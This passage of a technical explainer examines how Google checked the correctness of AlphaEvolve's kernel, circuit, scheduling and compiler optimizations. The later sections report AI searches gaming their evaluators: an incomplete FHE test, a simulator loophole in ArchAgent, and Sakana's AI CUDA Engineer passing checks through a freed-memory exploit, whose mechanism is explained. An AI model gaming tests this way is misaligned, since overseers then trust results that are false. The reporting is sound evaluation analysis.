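*f* = 0.01 / 0.23 ≈ 4.3%

So the kernel took roughly 4 to 5% of training time. If the 1% is rounded, the actual figure could be anywhere from 0.5% to 1.5%, which would put the kernel's share between about 2% and 8%.

Even this estimate assumes that the 23% is the speedup in the kernel's total running time. If it is a simple average over shapes, the estimate could be far off. Suppose one shape accounts for 90% of the kernel's time and becomes 3% faster, while another accounts for the remaining 10% and becomes 43% faster. The average speedup is 23%, but the kernel's total time falls by only 5.6%. The kernel would then need to take up about 18% of training time to produce a 1% reduction in training time.

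The paper doesn't fully explain how the team averaged the speedup. It describes the search as optimizing one "important" kernel but reports an average speedup "across all kernels", perhaps because the team counted each shape as a separate kernel. It also doesn't specify whether the average covers the search shapes, the held-out shapes or both, or whether common shapes count for more.

The 1% may have been calculated from the 23% and the kernel's share of training time, although measuring it directly should have been practical. Training repeats nearly the same step many thousands of times, so Google could have switched between the old and new rules and compared the average time per step. The paper describes no such test, though Google may have run one. Google Cloud's account of AlphaEvolve repeats both figures, but it isn't independent evidence because Google Cloud is part of the same company.

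### How far "correct by construction" goes

Novikov and colleagues argue that the kernel stays correct by construction because AlphaEvolve changes how the kernel divides the multiplication, not the mathematical operation. The argument is strong for exact arithmetic, because each output element is a sum of products, and splitting a sum into parts doesn't change its total. But rounding can still change, and the argument holds only if the kernel handles every tile size correctly.

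#### Rounding

Two of the three tile dimensions determine which output elements the kernel computes together. Only the third, along *k*, splits the sum, and it determines how many products the kernel handles before loading the next tiles.

Suppose the kernel is summing four products: 100,000,000, 0, 3 and 3. It adds up each tile separately, then adds the result to a 32-bit floating-point running total. Near 100,000,000, the values this total can hold are 8 apart. With one product per tile, the kernel adds each 3 separately, and the total rounds back to 100,000,000 both times. With two products per tile, it first computes 3 + 3 = 6, and adding 6 rounds the total up to 100,000,008. The exact sum is 100,000,006, so both results contain a rounding error.

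Real kernels may not add numbers this way. OpenXLA, the project behind the compiler that JAX uses, and *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs* (2026) both attribute small differences between GPU results to choices such as tile size.

*Taming Bitwise Behavior in GPU Kernels with Tensor Core* (Yang, Deng and colleagues, 2026) found that the effect of tiling on a kernel's output depends on the type of kernel. In a plain matrix multiplication on the GPUs studied, each hardware instruction adds a fixed number of products to the running total and rounds once. A longer tile makes the kernel issue more of these instructions before it loads new data, but the instructions still update the same total in the same order. Yang and colleagues compiled 6,304 versions of such a kernel for an NVIDIA GPU, and all returned identical bits. On an AMD GPU, 72 versions produced four different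 sets of results.

The results changed more often when kernels used split-K, a method that divides the sum among separate groups of threads and then combines the partial sums. Four split-K versions gave four different results. Operations that a kernel performs along with the multiplication can also affect whether the results match. When the kernel added a constant and replaced negative numbers with zero, all 192 versions on the NVIDIA chip gave identical results. When the kernel also computed a softmax, which involves another sum, 270 versions gave nine different results.

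These experiments used GPUs, but the Gemini kernel runs on TPUs, for which there is less public evidence. JAX's guide includes a test that requires its tiled kernel to exactly match standard JAX multiplication for 4096 × 4096 matrices. The test apparently passes, since the notebook then prints timings. But it covers only one set of tile sizes and doesn't show which sizes the standard version used.

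AlphaEvolve's rule may have changed rounding in Gemini's training, but this is an inference. The rule could have done so if it chose different tile lengths along the summed dimension and the kernel rounded between tiles. It might equally have left every bit of the results unchanged.

A change in rounding would not by itself be a fault. The old rule also chose different tile sizes for different shapes, so its results can't be assumed correct. Comparing both versions with a more precise calculation would show whether the new one has larger errors. Even if it doesn't, tiny differences can build up over a long training run. Yang and colleagues cite earlier work in which runs that differed only by effects this small produced meaningfully different models. Google couldn't reasonably require an identical model, but it could check whether the training loss, the error that training tries to reduce,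 stayed within the normal range.

A search can offer a stronger guarantee if it is limited to tile sizes that return the same bits. Yang and colleagues built a checker for this purpose, which analyzes compiled GPU kernels and groups those it can show are equivalent. They tested it on 51,152 versions of 47 kernels, and every pair the checker certified returned identical results. *CertiSum* (2026) describes another approach, exact accumulation, which keeps enough digits to avoid rounding until the end, so every order of addition gives the same answer.

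#### Errors at particular tile sizes

A kernel that works with the old rule's tile sizes may fail with sizes that rule never chose. For example, the simple kernel in JAX's guide calculates the number of steps by dividing the matrix dimension by the tile size and discarding any remainder. If the summed dimension is 4096 and the tile length is 1536, the kernel takes two steps, covers 3072 products and ignores the last 1024. The result would be wrong, but skipping a quarter of the work would save time, so a search that rewarded only speed would tend to favor such a tile.

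A production kernel would normally handle leftovers or reject tile sizes that don't fit. But Yang and colleagues found a bug of this type even in cuBLAS, NVIDIA's mature matrix library. In one case, each output should have been the sum of 8,648 products, but the library gave 960 products to each of nine groups of threads and left out the last eight. The bug affected only 60 of 110,813 random shapes in one set of tests, so a test with a few ordinary shapes would probably miss it.

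Such a bug shows why restricting a search to tile sizes isn't enough unless someone has also tested the kernel at the sizes the search may choose, though it doesn't suggest that Google's kernel had one. Differential testing would have been a natural addition, since the search was already running the kernel to time it. Novikov and colleagues describe random-input tests for AlphaEvolve's changes to an attention kernel, but none for the tiling rule. *Adapting AlphaEvolve to Optimize Fully Homomorphic Encryption on TPUs* (2026), which applies AlphaEvolve to code for computing on encrypted data, describes a loop that returns only correct programs to the database.

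### What Google has not disclosed

Google hasn't published the tiling rule, the matrix shapes or the TPU generation, so outsiders can't repeat the timings. It did publish the code for AlphaEvolve's scheduling rule in the same paper.

The missing results for individual shapes matter because an average can hide slowdowns. If a tenth of the shapes became 10% slower, the others would need to be only about 27% faster to keep the average at 23%. A team whose model used one of the slower shapes would have been better off with the old rule. An operator could keep the old rule for those shapes, but the paper doesn't mention such a fallback.

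There are no published comparisons of the kernel's outputs before and after the change, or of training losses under the two rules, though Google may have made both comparisons internally. Outsiders could make some of these comparisons themselves if the training run were fully documented. *OPEN-1B* (2026) comes with software for checking any step of its model's main training run on widely available processors, and the result should match bit for bit. Gemini's developers offer the public nothing comparable.

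It is also unclear who approved the tiling rule and whether Google rolled it out in stages. Google made the decision internally, whereas LLVM reviewed the AlphaDev routines in public. In a May 2026 update, Novikov and colleagues call AlphaEvolve a "core component" of Google's infrastructure but add nothing about how the company tested this rule. A serious fault in the kernel could have spoiled a very expensive training run, so Google had a strong reason to notice one. A small loss of accuracy or a slowdown on a few shapes would have been easier to miss.

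## AlphaEvolve's rewrites of an attention kernel and a TPU circuit

For Gemini's matrix-multiplication kernel, AlphaEvolve could change only how the kernel divided its work. In two other projects, Google let it rewrite the computation itself, in the low-level code of an attention kernel and in a TPU arithmetic circuit. A rewrite could easily compute the wrong answer, so someone had to show that the new version was equivalent to the old one.

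### The attention kernel

Attention is the step in a transformer, the type of network behind most language models, that determines how much each word influences the others. For each word, the kernel computes a score *s*ᵢ for every word it may draw on, then takes a weighted average of their values *v*ᵢ:

output = Σ *e*^(*s*ᵢ) *v*ᵢ / Σ *e*^(*s*ᵢ)

FlashAttention, the most common implementation, works through the words in blocks, so it never has to store the full table of scores in main memory. It keeps only the largest score, the total weight and the weighted sum so far. Like the careful version of softmax, it measures each weight relative to the largest score, so it has to scale down both totals whenever it finds a larger one.

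Suppose the first word has score 1 and value 10, and the second has score 3 and value 20. After the first word, the total weight is 1 and the weighted sum is 10. The second score is larger by 2, so the kernel multiplies both totals by *e*⁻², or about 0.135, before adding the second word's weight of 1 and value of 20. The total weight becomes 1.135 and the weighted sum 21.35, so the average is 18.8. Without the scaling step, the average would be 30/2 = 15.

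Google writes the attention kernel in Pallas, an extension of JAX, and surrounds it with JAX code that prepares the inputs and processes the outputs. The XLA compiler then translates all of this code through a series of intermediate representations, versions of the program that each add more detail about the hardware. AlphaEvolve edited these versions directly. Novikov and colleagues considered this hard because the compiler had already optimized the code, and its format is meant for debugging, not editing. They chose one configuration to optimize, from a widely used transformer that runs on GPUs.

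The attention kernel became 32% faster, and the code that prepares its inputs and processes its outputs became 15% faster. In the announcement, Novikov and colleagues describe the kernel's speedup as "up to" 32.5%, which would make it a maximum. They don't report a combined speedup for the two parts or a speedup for the whole model.

Neither account reports that Google deployed this version. The paper mentions only the potential to build such optimizations into compilers. Doing so would require a broader correctness check, because a compiler might apply the same edit to other programs, where it could be wrong. If engineers instead kept the edited code separate, they would have to redo or recheck the edits whenever the compiler generated new code.

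### Random tests and expert review

During the search, Google compared every edited version with the original on random inputs. This differential testing would easily catch a missing scaling step, because in random data a larger score often appears after the first block. It is less likely to catch errors in unusual cases. For example, attention kernels often exclude a word by setting its score to minus infinity. If every word is excluded, the largest score is also minus infinity, and subtracting it from itself gives NaN. A well-written kernel has separate code for this case. An edit that deleted that code could save time and still pass every test in which at least one word remained.

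According to Novikov and colleagues, human experts then "rigorously confirmed" that the final version was correct for all possible inputs. This is a much stronger claim than saying it passed random tests, but the paper doesn't include the experts' argument.

The narrow target probably made the experts' job easier. With a single configuration, they may not have had to consider other array sizes, where leftover elements often cause bugs. They could also have examined the edits one at a time. For instance, if an edit loaded data earlier, they would have had to show that no instruction between the new position and the old one changed that data.

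It's also unclear what standard of correctness the experts used. If AlphaEvolve changed the order of additions, they would have needed to decide how much rounding difference to accept. They would also have needed to check for overflow, which an argument based on exact arithmetic may not rule out. Google hasn't published the edits, the random inputs or the tolerance, so outsiders can't tell whether the experts' confirmation was a written proof or a careful code review.

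### The TPU circuit

The second rewrite was of a circuit in the TPU's matrix multiplication unit. Hardware engineers describe such circuits in Verilog, a language for specifying what each register stores and how its contents change each clock cycle. Synthesis tools then turn the description into logic gates. AlphaEvolve started from Verilog that engineers had already heavily optimized. The goal was to reduce the circuit's area and power consumption.

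AlphaEvolve found a simple rewrite of the TPU circuit that removed unnecessary bits. TPU designers validated the change, and Google added it to the design of an upcoming TPU. Novikov and colleagues acknowledge in the paper, but not in the announcement, that downstream synthesis tools had independently found the same saving. So the finished chip would probably have been just as small without AlphaEvolve. They describe the benefit as finding the saving earlier, in the source code, and give no figures for area or power.

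The overlap is also some evidence that the bits were unnecessary, since synthesis tools are supposed to remove logic only when it can't affect the outputs. But someone still had to check that the new Verilog removed them without breaking anything else.

The AlphaEvolve paper says the final proposal must pass "robust verification methods" but doesn't name them. The standard method for checking a circuit rewrite is formal equivalence checking, which proves that two circuits always give the same outputs. A Google job advertisement, *ASIC Formal Verification Engineer, TPU Compute*, lists experience with equivalence checking and with formally proving that floating-point adders and multipliers are correct. So the TPU team probably uses these methods, but the advertisement isn't evidence that the team used them on this circuit.

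### How a solver compares two circuits

An equivalence checker joins the two circuits into one, called a miter. The miter feeds the same inputs to both circuits and compares each pair of outputs with a gate that produces 1 if they differ. It combines these results into a single output, which is 1 if any pair differs.

The checker uses a solver, a program that searches for values satisfying a logical formula, to look for an input that makes the final output 1. If the solver proves that no such input exists, the circuits are equivalent. If it finds one, engineers can use this counterexample to locate the bug. *A Survey on LLM-Integrated Hardware Design Verification* (2026) describes systems that return such counterexamples to a language model, which then tries to repair its circuit.

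If a circuit multiplies two 4-bit numbers, each number is at most 15, so the product is at most 225. Eight bits can represent numbers up to 255, so a ninth result bit would always be 0. The checker can prove that removing this bit is safe by running the original circuit and a version with the bit fixed at 0 on all 16 × 16 = 256 pairs of inputs and comparing the results.

Removing the eighth bit as well would make some products wrong. For example, 12 × 11 is 132, but the smaller circuit would return 4. The error affects 32 of the 256 pairs, so a test with five random pairs would miss it about half the time, while a solver would find one of the 32.

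With wider inputs, exhaustive testing is practical for some circuits but not others. Slides by Google's Norm Jouppi describe TPU hardware that multiplies numbers in BF16, a 16-bit format, keeps every bit of the product, and adds the products in 32-bit floating point. Two BF16 inputs have about 4.3 billion combinations, which would take a few seconds to test at a billion per second. But a circuit that also adds the product to a 32-bit running total has 64 input bits, far too many to test exhaustively. Google hasn't disclosed the rewritten circuit's number format.

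A solver can handle many inputs at once. It assigns a value to one wire, works out the consequences, and continues until it finds a solution or a contradiction. If it finds a contradiction, it records which assignments caused it, so it can skip every other input that would lead to the same one. The checker can also look for pairs of internal wires, one in each circuit, that always have the same value, and treat each pair as a single wire. This leaves much less to prove if a rewrite changes only a small part of the circuit, as removing a few bits probably does.

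Multipliers are still hard to verify because a result bit can depend on many input bits through long chains of carries. A solver may run out of time without proving or disproving equivalence. *RTLREX* (2026) describes a system that recovers readable hardware code from logic gates and splits these inconclusive checks into smaller proofs. For hard cases, its AI agent can restructure part of the circuit into an intermediate version, then prove that this version matches both the original circuit and the recovered code.

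Language models can also write the proof. In a pilot on 30 small problems, *CktFormalizer* (2026) tested whether models could prove in Lean that circuits met their specifications. The models completed 16 proofs, or 19 with feedback from Lean at each step. A failed attempt takes time but doesn't let a wrong circuit through, though a proven circuit can still be wrong if its specification is wrong.

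### Allowed inputs and timing

Whether a bit is necessary can depend on which inputs the rest of the chip sends. If the two 4-bit inputs are always decimal digits, neither exceeds 9, so the product is at most 81 and seven bits are enough. An equivalence checker that tests all 4-bit inputs will report a counterexample such as 15 × 15. Engineers can restrict the check to inputs of 9 or less, but they then have to verify that the rest of the chip never sends a larger one.

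Google hasn't explained whether the removed bits were unnecessary for every input or only for those the TPU sends. The synthesis tools also found the saving, so the redundancy could probably be detected from the circuit description without knowing how the chip uses the circuit.

Registers can also complicate the comparison. If a rewrite moves work from one clock cycle to another, the two circuits' registers may hold different values at a given moment even though the circuits produce the same results. The checker then has to compare sequences of inputs and outputs, which is harder than comparing one set at a time.

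A smaller equivalent circuit can also be too slow. In a *CktFormalizer* experiment that tried to reduce area, signals in the selected design arrived 0.37 nanoseconds too late, as they had in the starting design. *FormalRTL* (2026), which uses equivalence checking to guide language models in writing circuits, reports that the verified circuits are usually larger and slower than engineers' versions. A chip team therefore has to measure area, power and timing separately, and repeat the timing checks after layout, when the wire lengths are known.

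### The circuit announced in May 2026

In May 2026, a year after the first announcement, Novikov and colleagues published an update in which Jeff Dean, Google's chief scientist for AI, credits AlphaEvolve with a circuit design "so counterintuitive yet efficient" that Google built it into the silicon of its next-generation TPUs. The update also describes AlphaEvolve as a regular tool for optimizing these chips.

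This is probably a different circuit from the 2025 one, since "counterintuitive" is an odd description of removing unnecessary bits. But the update doesn't name the circuit or the chip, give any measurements, or explain how Google verified the design, and no detailed account seems to have appeared elsewhere.

Verification matters more for a counterintuitive design because engineers are less able to spot mistakes by reading it. An equivalence proof would apply however strange the circuit looked, but it might be harder to obtain because a design with a very different structure has fewer internal wires that match the old one. Hardware mistakes are also expensive because fixing a faulty circuit can mean manufacturing the chip again.

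### Published checks for encryption kernels

Google has published much more about its correctness checks for a different application of AlphaEvolve. *Adapting AlphaEvolve to Optimize Fully Homomorphic Encryption on TPUs* covers kernels for computing on encrypted data without decrypting it. The team worked with two encryption schemes: TFHE, for bits and short integers, and CKKS, for lists of real or complex numbers. The paper's correctness checks are an example of what a published record can include, but they aren't evidence of how Google checked the attention kernel or the TPU circuits.

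For TFHE, the evaluator encrypted random inputs, ran each candidate program on them, decrypted the results and compared them with the expected answers. For CKKS, it used a hidden test set of encrypted inputs with known encrypted outputs. Hiding the set made it harder for a candidate to exploit particular test cases, but the inputs were fixed, so a bug that none of them triggered could go undetected throughout the search.

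The researchers also built checks on the encryption parameters into the system. One estimated whether the parameters still provided at least 128-bit security, since a candidate could otherwise gain speed by weakening the encryption. Another ran long chains of operations to detect parameters that might cause decryption to fail. A short test can miss these failures because the schemes add random noise to encrypted data, and the noise grows with each operation until decryption gives the wrong answer.

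When the team tried to optimize an AND gate, an early version of the evaluator didn't test every value in a three-input lookup table. With three yes-or-no inputs, such a table has only eight entries, so the team changed the evaluator to test them all. They concluded that complete tests are essential to prevent reward hacking.

Within 24 hours on 100 TPU chips, the search made TFHE's bootstrap operation about 2.5 times as fast. This operation refreshes encrypted data so that computation can continue. The two CKKS operations became 1.31 and 1.18 times as fast. An early attempt to optimize polynomial multiplication separately had not sped up the full computation, so the team began scoring candidates by how long the complete bootstrap took.

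The largest single saving in TFHE came from removing a conversion to 8-bit integers. The conversion was unnecessary because the values always lie between 0 and 255, and BF16 can represent each of them exactly. BF16 can't represent 257 exactly, so the optimization is correct only because an earlier step keeps the values between 0 and 255. A later change to that step could make the kernel produce wrong results even if nobody edited the kernel.

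A programmer reviews the best program before merging it into the library. The researchers would like to replace some of this review with an automatic check that the new code is equivalent to the old, but they call this an unsolved research problem. They published the TFHE changes as three proposals to Jaxite, Google's open-source encryption library, where anyone can read and run the code.

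## AlphaEvolve's rules for scheduling data centers and inlining code

Google has also used AlphaEvolve to find rules that choose among options another program has already accepted as valid. One rule picks a machine for each job in Google's data centers. Another selects which function calls a compiler should replace with the function's own code. A bad choice by either rule wastes resources but shouldn't make any result wrong, so engineers have much less to prove than they did for the attention kernel or the TPU circuit. It is harder to tell whether a rule that did well on past workloads will do well on new ones.

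### The scheduling rule

Borg, the system that runs jobs across Google's data centers, has to find each job a machine with enough free processor capacity and memory. If jobs use up a machine's memory while half its processors sit idle, no further job fits, and Google calls the idle processors stranded. A better rule for assigning jobs leaves less capacity stranded, so the same machines can run more jobs. According to *A Taxonomy of Schedulers* (2025), people had already designed Borg's scoring to reduce stranded capacity, so AlphaEvolve probably started from a rule with the same purpose.

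AlphaEvolve's rule scores each machine, and Borg sends the job to the one with the highest score, subject to some other objectives. Let *c* be the share of a machine's free processor capacity that the job would take, and *m* the share of its free memory. Novikov and colleagues published the formula:

score = −(*c* + *m* + *m*/*c* + *c*/*m*)

The two ratios add up to 2 when *c* and *m* are equal and more than 2 when they differ, so they penalize an uneven fit. The other two terms penalize taking a large share of the free resources.

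Suppose a job needs 2 processors and 8 gigabytes of memory. Machine A has 4 processors and 16 gigabytes free, so *c* = *m* = 0.5 and the score is −(0.5 + 0.5 + 1 + 1) = −3.0. Machine B has 4 processors and 32 gigabytes free, so *c* = 0.5, *m* = 0.25, and the score is −(0.5 + 0.25 + 0.5 + 2) = −3.25. The job goes to machine A, which has the higher score, and leaves exactly enough room there for a second job of the same kind. On machine B, two such jobs would use up the processors and strand 16 gigabytes of memory.

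A lopsided fit can still score higher than a balanced one. For example, a nearly empty machine with *c* = 0.1 and *m* = 0.2 scores −2.8, which is higher than machine A's score.

### Why the rule can't choose an unsuitable machine

The rule only ranks machines that Borg has already found to be available and able to run the job. The formula doesn't check this. Without Borg's check, the rule would rank a machine that is too small, with *c* = *m* = 1.2 and a score of −4.4, above one that could run the job, with *c* = 0.9, *m* = 0.2 and a score of about −5.8.

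A machine can also fill up after Borg has listed it. *A Taxonomy of Schedulers* describes several Borg schedulers that work in parallel and don't reserve resources while they decide. If two of them give the same resources to different jobs, Borg puts all the jobs involved back in the queue, whatever scoring rule it uses.

The published code does not check for requests of zero. If a job requests processors but no memory, *m* is 0 and calculating *c*/*m* means dividing by zero. The code is written in Python, where this normally stops the program with an error. Google's production version may handle the case, or Borg may never pass a zero to the rule. But the argument that the rule is correct by construction covers only which machine the rule can choose, and it holds only if the rule returns a score.

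### From the simulator to the fleet

AlphaEvolve started its search from the scheduling rule then in production. It scored candidate rules in a simulator of Google's data centers, using historical snapshots of jobs and machine capacity across the fleet.

Google then tested the winning rule on recent workloads and capacity that the search had not used. This is a better held-out set than a random half of the old snapshots, which would have come from the same period as the search data. But Google probably ran this test in the same simulator, in which case an error in the simulator could have inflated both results.

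The new rule beat the old one on the held-out data, and Google rolled it out to the entire fleet. Novikov and colleagues report that measurements after deployment confirmed the simulator's results and showed that the rule recovers an average of 0.7% of Google's computing resources that would otherwise be stranded. They wrote in the May 2025 announcement that the rule had been in production for more than a year.

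Of the four optimizations in the AlphaEvolve paper, the scheduling rule has the most complete set of performance checks. The last check is the most useful because it doesn't depend on the simulator. But the paper doesn't explain how Google made this measurement, which required estimating how many resources the old rule would have stranded on the same jobs. Google may have compared the two rules during a staged rollout or replayed later workloads under the old rule. The paper also gives no margin of error for the 0.7% and no simulator prediction to compare it with.

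The figure may also have changed, because Google tailored the rule to its own workloads and capacity, which keep changing, while the published formula is fixed. The formula also accounts only for processors and memory, not for whether a placement strands accelerators. Google's May 2026 update on AlphaEvolve doesn't mention the scheduling rule.

### What an average can hide

As with the tiling rule, a good average could hide cases where the new rule does worse than the old one. *Robustness Starts with the Objective* (Karimi, Bostandoost and colleagues, 2026) tested how often this happens with rules written by language models. One task, based on request records from Microsoft's Azure cloud, was to decide which requests to admit to a GPU batch of limited size. Rules selected for their average result beat first-come, first-served by 26% to 30% on average but did worse on 6% to 8% of held-out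 request streams.

Most of the failures were on short streams. The rules rejected low-value requests to wait for better ones, which often never came on a short stream. Adding harder cases to the search didn't solve the problem, because gains on other cases could still offset a bad failure.

Changing the score did help. Karimi and colleagues ran the new rule and the old one on the same workload, took the difference in cost, and averaged the worst 5% of those differences. Rules selected on this score did worse than first-come, first-served on fewer than 0.01% of streams, but their average gain fell to 12%.

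Another of their tasks, fitting virtual machines onto servers with limited processors and memory, was closer to Borg's. Even the rules selected for their average result beat the old rule on average over the worst 5% of workloads. The safer score improved both the average and the worst cases, and all five rules it produced passed a final test on about 28,000 new workloads. In a similar packing task with artificial workloads, none of the five passed. So Google's rule may well have no serious bad cases, but the 0.7% average can't show whether it does. Google could run this kind of test in its simulator, but a pass would apply only to the mix of workloads tested, so Google would have to repeat the test when the mix changed.

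### Why Google preferred readable code

Novikov and colleagues report that Google chose AlphaEvolve over deep reinforcement learning for assigning jobs to machines because the resulting code performed better and was easier to interpret, debug, predict and deploy. They publish no figures for the comparison.

If Borg puts a job on an unexpected machine, an engineer can calculate the formula's scores by hand and find out which term was responsible. An engineer can also spot the division by zero by reading one line. A neural network would allow neither, and the cluster manager would have to run it for every decision. But nobody can tell from the formula whether it will recover 0.7% of Google's resources or none, since that depends on the jobs.

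### Magellan's rules for inlining

Readability also motivated Magellan, a Google project that uses AlphaEvolve to write decision rules for compilers. Its main target was inlining, in which a compiler replaces a function call with a copy of the function. Suppose a function has 20 instructions and each call takes 3. If the program calls the function once, inlining shrinks the code from 23 instructions to 20. If it calls the function from three places, inlining grows the code from 29 instructions to 60. Inlining can also let the compiler simplify the code further, and each decision affects later ones, so the best choice is hard to predict.

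LLVM has a handwritten rule for these decisions, and Google also has a neural network for them. The network is part of a system that Google Research's *MLGO* introduces to replace a handwritten rule that had become hard to improve. The talk *Magellan* (Chen, Novikov and colleagues, 2025) lists mobile Chrome, the Fuchsia operating system and Google's Android search app as users of the network. Adding a neural network to a compiler takes a lot of engineering, whereas AlphaEvolve's rule is ordinary C++.

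LLVM checks whether it may legally inline a call before it runs the rule, which returns only yes or no. *Magellan* (Chen, Novikov and colleagues, 2026) concludes that the compiler's output is therefore always correct, whatever the rule returns. This argument is strong but has limits. The rule is a program running inside the compiler, so it could crash or take too long. In the more flexible version of the search, the rule also receives the compiler's own representation of the code, and the argument holds only if the rule doesn't change it. A new pattern of inlining can also expose an old bug in another part of the compiler.

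### Tests on other versions and other programs

The search started from a rule that never inlined anything and looked for rules that would shrink one of Google's internal search applications. It scored each rule by the size of the finished program, whereas the neural network's training had used a proxy metric, the size of separately compiled pieces. After a day and a half, the best rule made the application 5.23% smaller than LLVM's handwritten rule did. Tuning the rule's numerical settings with a separate program improved the result further.

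Chen and colleagues tested the best rule on four monthly snapshots of the application to see whether the gain would last as the code changed. The reduction stayed between 5.75% and 5.95%, slightly better than the neural network's. But the network was about two years old and had stayed competitive without retraining despite changes to the code, while the new rule's test covered only a few months.

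A broader test covered more than ten production programs from different areas, including search infrastructure and embedded software. The new rule made them 8.79% smaller on average, compared with 8.52% for the neural network. The new rule did better on most but not all of the programs, and a different selection could reverse which method did better on average. The much larger gap between both methods and LLVM's handwritten rule is more reliable, and measurement error can't explain it because program size involves no timing noise.

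The discovered rule has 143 lines of code, compared with 2,115 for LLVM's. One of its main ideas is to inline functions that the program calls only once, as in the 20-instruction example. Chen and colleagues warn against drawing strong conclusions from the difference in length, because a rule that also had to account for speed might be longer.

### Weaker results for speed

To test for speed, the team compiled clang, LLVM's C++ compiler, with each candidate rule and measured how fast it ran. These measurements are noisy, and each one takes much longer than checking a file's size. With Gemini 2.5 Pro, the search stopped improving when its best rule was still 2.4% slower than LLVM's handwritten rule. With the newer Gemini 3 Pro, the search reached about the same speed as LLVM's rule after a week. It beat LLVM's rule, by 0.61%, only when the team gave Gemini 3 Pro the best rule from the Gemini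 2.5 Pro search as a starting point.

That last figure comes from the program used in the search, and Chen and colleagues report no test of the speed rule on other programs. They describe the gains as consistent, so they are less likely to be pure luck. But each round tried 40 settings, so some of the 0.61% may come from picking a setting that measured well by chance.

Magellan also produced a rule to help decide which values the processor keeps in its registers. The rule gives every value the same priority, and a large search workload ran 0.15% slower with it than with the existing rule. Chen and colleagues count this as a match, and the new rule is at least much simpler.

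The project's results for the XLA compiler are more preliminary. To divide a model among TPUs, the team followed a public contest that provided 5 examples for the search and kept 20 private ones for scoring. The private examples were properly held out, but the contest scored estimated performance rather than the running time of a real model. In the talk, Chen and colleagues say they had not yet tested either of their XLA rules in the full compiler.

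### Whether anyone adopted a Magellan rule

There is no public evidence that Google or LLVM has adopted an inlining rule from AlphaEvolve. In the October 2025 talk, the team calls the rule "production ready", which describes its suitability rather than its use. Three months later, the paper still describes the neural network as currently in use.

LLVM did receive a related patch in November 2025, *Add EvolutionInlineAdvisor (PR #166386)*, in which Chen (2025) proposed a place in the compiler where users could plug in rules from an AlphaEvolve-style search. The patch contained no discovered rule, and by default it inlined nothing. During review, Trofin (2025) asked for a test showing that the new mode behaved differently from the usual one. Merging the patch would only make such rules easier to try. Trofin is also a co-author of the Magellan paper, so this part of the review was less independent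 than LLVM's review of the AlphaDev routines.

In Google's May 2026 update, Novikov and colleagues write that AlphaEvolve "provided insights" for compiler strategies that made software nearly 9% smaller. That figure is close to Magellan's 8.79%, so it may restate the result of the test on production programs. Engineers may instead have written a new rule using ideas from the discovered one. Novikov and colleagues name no product that uses either rule.

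### Storage and cache rules

According to the same update, AlphaEvolve found a better compaction rule for Spanner, Google's distributed database. Spanner first writes new data to separate files and later merges them, which is called compaction. Each merge rewrites old data, so storing one gigabyte may eventually require writing ten. This ratio is called write amplification. Novikov and colleagues report that the new rule cut it by 20%, which would reduce the ten gigabytes in this example to eight.

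If the rule decides only when and what to merge, a poor decision shouldn't lose data. But a database can reduce writing just by merging less often, which leaves more files to search on each read. The update doesn't report whether reads became slower or describe any tests or a rollout. InfoQ's *Google's AlphaEvolve Reaches General Availability with Evolutionary Code Optimization as a Service* (2026) points out that all the performance figures in Google's product announcement come from Google or its customers, with no independent benchmarks. The article also conflates the 20% and 9% figures, making the reduction in software size look like a saving in Spanner's storage.

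Much more is public about the cache rules. A processor's cache holds recently used data in fast memory, and a replacement rule decides what to remove when the cache is full. Removing the wrong item slows the program but doesn't change its results. *ArchAgent* (Gupta, Jain and colleagues, 2026) used AlphaEvolve to write such rules and tested them in a processor simulator. On recorded workloads from Google, the best new rule made a four-core processor 8.2% faster than it was with the standard rule, which removes the least recently used item. The best earlier rule made it 2.9% faster.

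The search simulated only 20 million instructions per workload to save time, while the final test simulated 75 million. Both used the same 11 workloads, so the final test could show whether the gain lasted over a longer run but not whether it carried over to other programs. Cache rules can fail to carry over. Mockingjay, the best earlier rule on a standard set of benchmarks, made the simulated processor 9.5% slower than the least-recently-used method on Google's workloads. *Agentic Architect* (2026) reports a similar drop for a rule that a different AI search had developed from Mockingjay. The new rule was slightly better than Mockingjay overall, but both did much worse on Google workloads that the search hadn't used.

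A cache rule also has to be possible to build. Gupta and colleagues told the language models to use no more than 48 kilobytes of storage for the rule, but the models' designs sometimes exceeded such limits. A program could count the lines of code and reject candidates that were too long, but the storage a design would need on a chip was hard to calculate automatically, so people checked it by hand. The search also exploited a loophole in a popular simulator, which the team attributes to simulators being designed for people acting in good faith. All the speedups were measured in simulation, and neither the paper nor Google's update reports that a processor uses one of these rules.

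## GPU kernels that passed their tests and were wrong

Google hasn't published the matrix-multiplication and attention kernels that AlphaEvolve sped up, so outsiders can't test them. In February 2025, Sakana AI, a company in Tokyo, released thousands of kernels that language models had written for NVIDIA's GPUs, and claimed very large speedups. Within days, outside users found faults in the code that tested these kernels. Researchers have since found that some accepted kernels from other systems also give wrong results. The kernels from Sakana and these other systems all come from published research, and there is no public evidence that any of them ran in a production system.

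### Sakana's AI CUDA Engineer

Sakana's AI CUDA Engineer translates PyTorch code into kernels written in CUDA, NVIDIA's platform for programming its GPUs, and then tries to make them faster. Several language models propose new versions of a kernel after seeing up to five earlier ones, sorted from slowest to fastest (Lange, Prasad and colleagues, 2025, *The AI CUDA Engineer*). The system runs each new version, compares its output with PyTorch's and measures its speed.

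The team tried the system on all 250 tasks in KernelBench. For 186 tasks, the best kernel was at least as fast as PyTorch's. The median speedup was 1.52 times among those tasks and 1.34 times across all 250. For a few operations, the team reported speedups of 50 times or more. The company publicly claimed speedups of 10 to 100 times, according to the news article *Sakana AI Claims Its "AI CUDA Engineer" Can Deliver 10-100× Performance Gains* (2025).

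Users on X soon got very different results. One reported a threefold slowdown, according to Kowatek's *Sakana walks back claims*, a reposted news report. The same report quotes Lucas Beyer of OpenAI as saying that Sakana's code was subtly wrong. The newsletter Import AI (2025) describes a user who examined some of the kernels and pointed to a memory exploit in the evaluation code. By February 24, Sakana had conceded in a statement that this exploit let the system avoid the correctness check "in a number of cases".

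An exploit of this kind can be very simple. Suppose the test computes the correct answer and then frees the memory that held it. When the program allocates memory for the new kernel's output, it may get the same block back, with the correct answer still in it. A kernel that does nothing would then pass the comparison and run extremely fast.

David Ha, Sakana's chief executive, said that the system had "cheated" and that preliminary results put the real gain closer to 10% to 100%, according to a Nikkei Asia report summarized by Techmeme. Gains of that size make kernels 1.1 to 2 times as fast, and the median speedup in the original paper falls within that range. So the correction mostly removed the extreme results, which had attracted the attention.

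Sakana also released more than 17,000 kernels that it called "verified" and suggested using them to train other models. A wrong kernel in such a dataset can do harm even if nobody runs it, because a model trained on it may learn to make the same mistake.

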